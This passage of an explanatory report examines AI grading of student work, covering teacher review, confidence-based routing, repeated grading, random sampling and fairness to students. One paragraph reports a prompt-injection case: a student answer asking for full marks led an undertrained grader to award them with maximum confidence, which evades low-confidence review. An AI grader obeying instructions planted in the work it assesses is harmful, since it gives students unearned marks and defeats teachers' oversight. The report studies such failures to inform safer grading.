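| Text on limitations and use | 48.7% | 63.2% |

The difference was statistically significant for correct answers but not for wrong ones. The students who read the longer text seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones. A teacher who reacted the same way would override more correct grades and fix few additional wrong ones.

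The study is too small to show that such texts are useless. By a rough calculation from the published averages, its results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in the acceptance of wrong answers to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. The participants in Puppart and Aru's study were teenagers solving puzzles, whereas teachers have years of practice at judging the kind of work they review.

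Students who took longer over an answer were more likely to reject it, whether it was correct or wrong. Slower students may have been less sure, so this does not prove that slowing people down changes their decisions. It is still a reason to be careful with screens that force teachers to wait before accepting a mark, because the delay could lead them to reject more correct marks as well as more wrong ones.

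Longer, practical training looks more promising. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of them learned how language models fail, then practised judging a model's answers and deciding what to do next. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Some of the suggested prompts left out important information, so they tended to produce poor answers. After using one of these prompts, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop group also judged more accurately whether an answer was correct.

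The researchers could not assign pupils to the workshop at random, because they had to fit it around class timetables. They also left out 27 pupils who attended it but missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Two days is also too short to show whether pupils retain the lesson. But a two-hour workshop takes a teacher only as long as grading 12 essays at 10 minutes each, while judging first takes extra time on every batch.

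People can still be misled by bad advice after a substantial course. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, which gave some of them accurate suggestions and others suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. The physicians who received the flawed advice scored lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all 44 physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether those given flawed advice would have done even worse without it.

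## Checking only some grades

Having the teacher judge before she sees the AI's grade, improving the screens and training her all assume that she looks at every grade. Selective review gives her fewer grades to check and more time for each. A teacher with 5 hours for 150 essays could grade 30 of them properly, at her usual 10 minutes each. Whether this protects students depends on which 30 the software selects. It can select them by its confidence in the grade, by risk (such as a mark close to a fail) or at random.

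### Routing by confidence

The usual method is to send the teacher the answers on which the AI's confidence is lowest. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier grading programs that did this, with a confidence threshold set on trial data to limit scoring errors. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, apply the idea to a language model, in four steps:

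1. The AI calculates how probable each possible mark is and proposes the most probable one.
2. The probability of that mark becomes the AI's confidence.
3. The researchers calibrate the confidence, which means comparing it with results on answers that people have already marked and correcting it where it is too high or too low.
4. The software releases marks at or above a threshold and sends the other answers to the teacher.

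The third step adjusts all the probabilities with a single number, *T*. Suppose an answer can get 0, 1 or 2 marks, and the AI gives these marks probabilities of 2%, 8% and 90%. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales them so that they add up to 100%. If *T* is 2, the probabilities become 10%, 21% and 69%. The AI still proposes 2 marks, but with a threshold of 80%, the answer would now go to the teacher.

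The right value of *T* varied between the three sets of answers that Raikote and colleagues used. The AI's confidence was too high on engineering and primary-school science questions, but too low on a university data mining course. A school therefore can't assume that settings from another course will work.

Raikote and colleagues report that their system automatically scored 35 to 65% of answers at "expert-level quality", which they define as a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80. This statistic compares the disagreements between two markers with the disagreements expected by chance:

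Quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreements ÷ squared disagreements expected by chance)

A one-mark disagreement counts as 1, a two-mark disagreement as 4 and a three-mark disagreement as 9. If these add up to 20 for a set of answers, and would add up to 100 if the same marks were paired at random, kappa is 1 − 20/100, or 0.80. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

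The marks that the system released reached a kappa of 0.80 on two of the three sets of answers, with 35% of the data mining answers and 45% of the engineering answers released. On the science questions, which were all new to the AI, the highest kappa was 0.764. In the next batch of science answers, the system released 43%, but kappa was only 0.410. Teachers who write new questions every year would often be using the AI to grade questions that are new to it.

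Some marks can also be badly wrong even when kappa is high. The marks the system released for 46 data mining answers had a kappa of 0.88, but five of those marks differed from the human mark by more than one point, on questions worth 5, 8 or 10 points.

### What the teacher doesn't see

In *CHiLLER*, the same team (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2027) tested a newer system on 180 answers from a past data mining exam. They counted any mark at least two points away from the teacher's as a large error. With a confidence threshold of 0.50, the system sent 29 answers (16.1%) to the teacher, including 9 of the 12 with large errors (75%).

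The other three large errors were among the 151 marks the system would have released without teacher review. Most smaller errors would also have been released, as the table shows. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, counts every mark that differed from the teacher's.

| Threshold | Answers sent to teacher | Large errors sent to teacher | Large errors released | All wrong marks released |
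| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 12 | 46 |
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 | 1 | 17 |

Routing found large errors much better than chance, since 29 answers picked at random would have contained about two on average. Nearly two-thirds of the answers it picked had a wrong mark, compared with about a quarter of all 180. The higher share of wrong marks also makes the teacher's job easier, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

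The 75% is uncertain because it is based on only 12 large errors. If we treat them as a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

In the test, nine of the 12 large errors were in answers selected for teacher review. No teacher reviewed answers during the test, because the researchers already had the grades from the exam, so the test did not measure how many errors a teacher would correct. A teacher who detected 60% of the large errors sent to her would correct five or six of the 12, or 45% on average.

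The 16.1% doesn't include the grading needed to prepare the system. The researchers used the teacher's grades for 796 of the exam's 976 answers to adapt the AI and calibrate its confidence. Including the 29 routed answers, a teacher following this procedure would have graded 825 answers, or 85% of the exam. CHiLLER is meant to learn from a small batch that the teacher grades first, which would save far more work, but the test doesn't show how well that works.

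*Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) reports a larger test on olympiad exams. In one analysis, an AI graded 1,898 question parts, 1,724 of them with high confidence and no flag for human review. Of these 1,724 grades, 87 (5%) still differed from the official mark by more than a point. If a student answered 20 such parts, each with an independent 5% chance of an error this large, there would be a 64% chance of at least one such error. The paper recommends using confidence to decide what people inspect first and leaving final acceptance to examiners.

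### When repeated gradings disagree

Another way to estimate confidence is to have the AI grade the same answer several times and see whether the marks agree. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with answers from 46 students to 130 coding exercises and open questions in an introductory programming course for psychology students at the University of Amsterdam. Each answer could receive a mark from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25.

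Three OpenAI models graded every answer 20 times. The researchers took the most common mark as the AI's mark and the share of the 20 gradings that gave it as the certainty. On the later assignments, they flagged every answer with a certainty below 70%. They simulated human review by replacing the AI's mark on each flagged answer with one from a randomly chosen human grader. Four of the researchers had graded the answers beforehand and recorded how long the grading took.

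The method reduced manual grading time by 40 to 90%, according to the paper's abstract, but larger savings don't necessarily mean that it worked better. On the later assignments, single models saved more than 80% in some cases, partly because they gave many wrong marks consistently, so nobody regraded them, according to Korthals and colleagues. Combining the three models caught more errors and gave results about as accurate as a typical human grader's, but usually saved 26 to 58% because more answers went to people.

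The researchers also tried GPT-5, a larger model that reasons before it answers, and concluded that models like it "might eliminate the need for human oversight of LLM grading entirely". Their comparison of students' course grades doesn't fully support this. For each student, they calculated the range of course grades the human graders would have given, then counted how many AI grades fell outside it.

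| Grading method | Students outside the human range (of 46) | Largest miss, on a 10-point scale | Approximate manual time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, graded once | 12 | 0.5 | 100% |
| GPT-5, most common of seven marks | 10 | 0.6 | 100% |
| GPT-5, with flagged answers regraded | 6 | 0.5 | 93% |
| GPT-5 and two other models, with flagged answers regraded | 2 | 0.3 | 40% |

GPT-5's misses were mostly small, and a school might reasonably accept them on weekly exercises. But human regrading moved several students into the range and took only about 7% of the usual time. A miss of half a grade point also matters to a student near the pass mark.

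The tasks suited an AI grader unusually well. The researchers rewrote some rubrics after an earlier model misread them, and they left out two questions that their grading setup couldn't handle. The human graders also agreed closely with each other, which is much less common with essays. When the Cambridge-led team tested newer models on university essays, the degree class the AI gave matched the human grader's only about half the time. Models newer than GPT-5 may well need no routine checking on short programming answers, but the Amsterdam study gives no reason to expect the same for a history essay.

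Korthals and colleagues also point out that the EU's AI Act classifies AI grading as high-risk and requires human oversight, so in Europe even an accurate model would need human supervision.

### Errors that raise no flag

Repeated grading can reveal an AI's random errors but not its consistent ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) divides an AI judge's error into a systematic part (the average error over many runs) and the fluctuation around that average. More runs reduce the effect of the fluctuation but don't change the systematic part.

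Suppose two essays both deserve 14 out of 20. The AI grades each essay five times, giving the first 12, 16, 13, 15 and 14, and the second 9 every time. The first essay is flagged for teacher review because its marks vary, even though they average 14. The second goes to the student without review, with a mark five points too low.

Combining different models helps if they make different mistakes. In Amsterdam, adding two weaker models to GPT-5 exposed some answers that GPT-5 had marked wrongly but consistently. This may work less well on essays, where the Cambridge-led team found that leading models tended to make the same mistakes.

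An error in reading the page can also affect every later grading. No More Marking's *What to do if you spot an AI error* advises schools that use its AI to judge handwritten work. It says the most common error is in transcribing the handwriting, and that the transcription can be better than what the pupil wrote, which raises the score. If the software transcribes the page once and then grades the text 20 times, all 20 marks could agree perfectly and still be too high.

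Students may deliberately cause confident grading errors. When Raikote and colleagues gave CHiLLER an answer that asked for full marks, a version with too little training on the course awarded full marks with maximum confidence. If teachers reviewed only low-confidence grades, that mark would have been released without review.

An AI can also apply a mistaken rule consistently. According to the newsletter ClassCloud, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the Lowell administrator, reviewed nearly 1,000 of the Massachusetts essays and found that the AI had taken points off students who quoted the passage without quotation marks. The state attributed the wrong scores to a temporary technical fault. Whatever the cause, an AI that applied such a rule every time would give no sign of uncertainty.

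The workflow that Sapkota and Murshed propose for mathematics exams covers some of these cases because it also flags similar answers that received different treatment. It ranks the flags by severity, effect on the score and confidence, so a teacher who runs out of time will at least have seen the worst ones. But there is no inconsistency to flag if the AI takes a mark off every student who uses an unusual method.

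### What a random sample can show

Someone has to read unflagged work to find the errors in it. The simplest way to choose which work to read is at random, because an error the AI made with high confidence is then as likely to be sampled as any other error.

Suppose the AI has graded 150 essays and 15 of the marks (10%) are wrong. A random sample of 20 would contain two wrong marks on average, but has about a 10% chance of containing none. A teacher could therefore read all 20 carefully, find nothing wrong and still have 15 students with wrong marks.

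A clean sample rules out very high error rates. If 20 of the 150 marks were wrong, the chance that the sample would miss them all would be just under 5%. The teacher can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 20 are wrong, but she can't tell whether the number is 0, 5 or 15. She would need to read 26 essays to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 15 wrong marks.

Finding rare errors takes much larger samples. CHiLLER released three large errors among 151 answers, and a random sample of 20 answers from that set would have missed all three about 65% of the time. A department could combine samples from several classes over a term to estimate how often such errors occur, but by then most of the affected students would have had their grades for weeks.

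These calculations assume that the teacher notices every wrong mark in the sample. If 15 marks in the class are wrong and she notices only 60% of those in her sample, the chance that she finds none rises from 10% to 28%. She will notice more if she marks the sampled essays before seeing the AI's marks.

Planting wrong marks can help estimate how many errors the teacher misses. Suppose a colleague adds ten essays with deliberately wrong marks to her samples over the term, and she corrects six of them. In one sample of 20, she also finds two real errors. At a detection rate of 60%, that sample probably contained about 3.3 errors, which suggests about 25 wrong marks among all 150 essays, compared with 15 if she had caught every error. This estimate is rough because it relies on only ten planted marks and two real errors, but it is better than assuming that she caught them all.

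A school could test the routing in a similar way by adding essays whose correct marks it knows. Some should be difficult for an AI, such as a fluent essay with no argument or a good answer in an unusual style. If the AI marks one of these wrongly and the software doesn't flag it, the school has found a type of error that its teachers would not see.

### Exam bodies that use samples

Some US testing programmes already check a sample of computer-scored work. *Automated Engines Score Essays Like Humans* (Ravipati, 2016) reported that states in PARCC, a group that shared school tests, planned to have computers score about two-thirds of essays that year and to give a random 10% of all responses a second score.

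Texas combines random samples with confidence routing. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* describes a design for the state's school tests that sends 25% of responses to people. These include responses on which the computer has low confidence, responses it marks as unusual, and a random sample. The agency was considering whether to reach 25% by raising the confidence threshold or by enlarging the random sample. Raising the threshold would catch more of the errors that the computer's confidence can reveal, while enlarging the sample would provide more information about errors that the confidence measure misses.

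In Massachusetts, a computer scores essays in grades 3 to 8, and people also score 10% of them. DESE sends any essay the computer cannot score to a person. Every grade 10 essay gets one score from the computer and one from a person. The state didn't discover the faulty scores of 2025 through the 10% sample. There were so few that even if the people scoring the sample had disagreed with every one, the overall disagreement rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points. A sample that gives a good estimate of the average error rate can easily miss a brief fault unless someone also compares results between days or batches.

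A classroom teacher could combine the two methods, as Texas does. If routing worked as well on essays as CHiLLER did on short answers, which it may not, she would receive about 24 of her 150 essays. She could add a random 20 from the rest. Grading all 44 at 10 minutes each would take a little over seven hours, compared with 25 hours for all 150 without AI. This would save her much more time than she could save while reading every essay, and she would have some evidence about the 106 she didn't read.

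### A person or the AI, but not both

Confidence routing requires deciding what to show the teacher when a difficult answer reaches her. Agarwal and colleagues provide some evidence from radiology. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them.

On average, the AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' assessments. They made assessments better when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition but worse when it was uncertain, and these effects offset each other. The predictions didn't save time either, and if anything radiologists worked about 4% more slowly with them.

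Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the harm from mistakes and the cost of radiologists' time. They concluded that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. For cloudy areas in the lungs, a common finding, radiologists would handle about half the cases if a missed diagnosis was harmful enough, mostly without AI help.

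In grading, the equivalent would be to release the AI's confident marks and have the teacher mark the uncertain answers without seeing what the AI proposed. CHiLLER releases the confident marks but shows the teacher the proposed mark on the answers it sends her, although that mark was exactly right on only 10 of the 29. If teachers react as the radiologists did, seeing the AI's mark is most likely to make her own less accurate on these answers. Hiding it until she has entered hers would take very little effort.

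Ofqual's finding that sighted reviews were more accurate than single blind re-marks does not count strongly against this, because the original marks in that study came from trained examiners. A second marker has much less to gain from seeing a mark that the software has selected because it is probably wrong.

The case for letting the AI decide the rest alone is weaker. When the radiology AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists with its help. A school would need similar evidence for its own assignments. It might get that evidence for short answers with clear mark schemes, but the Cambridge results make this unlikely for essays at present. Agarwal and colleagues also say it is an open question whether their conclusion applies to generative AI. They find that if radiologists learned to combine the AI's predictions with their own information correctly,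 many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help.

### Students whose work nobody reads

If a school has told students that a teacher checks every grade, selective review breaks that promise for most of them, even if the grades are accurate. Kang makes this objection to the Massachusetts tests in *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*. Students are not allowed to have ChatGPT write their essays or summarise their reading, yet the state has a model read their essays and, according to Kang, looks at only 10% of them. Kang considers this disrespectful to children who have been told to do their best.

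The objection is weaker if the school tells students in advance which work a teacher will read. It is also weaker if the teacher would otherwise skim everything. A teacher who skims 150 essays in 5 hours can't give any student much attention, while one who reads 30 properly can respond to what those students wrote. But this does little for the other 120 students, especially if the assignment asked for something personal.

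Confidence routing may also leave the same students out of teacher review every time. Korthals and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in their data, but they warn that writing style or language could affect how often the software flags a student's work. A student who writes clear, conventional answers might go a year without a teacher reading one, while a classmate with an unusual style has their work read regularly.

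Random samples are fairer, but they still leave some students out. If the teacher draws a new random 20 from 150 students for each of ten assignments, each student has a 24% chance of never being chosen, so about 36 students would go the whole year without a teacher reading their work. She can avoid this by shuffling the class list once at the start and taking the next 20 names each time. Each assignment still gets a random sample, and she reads something by every student within eight assignments.
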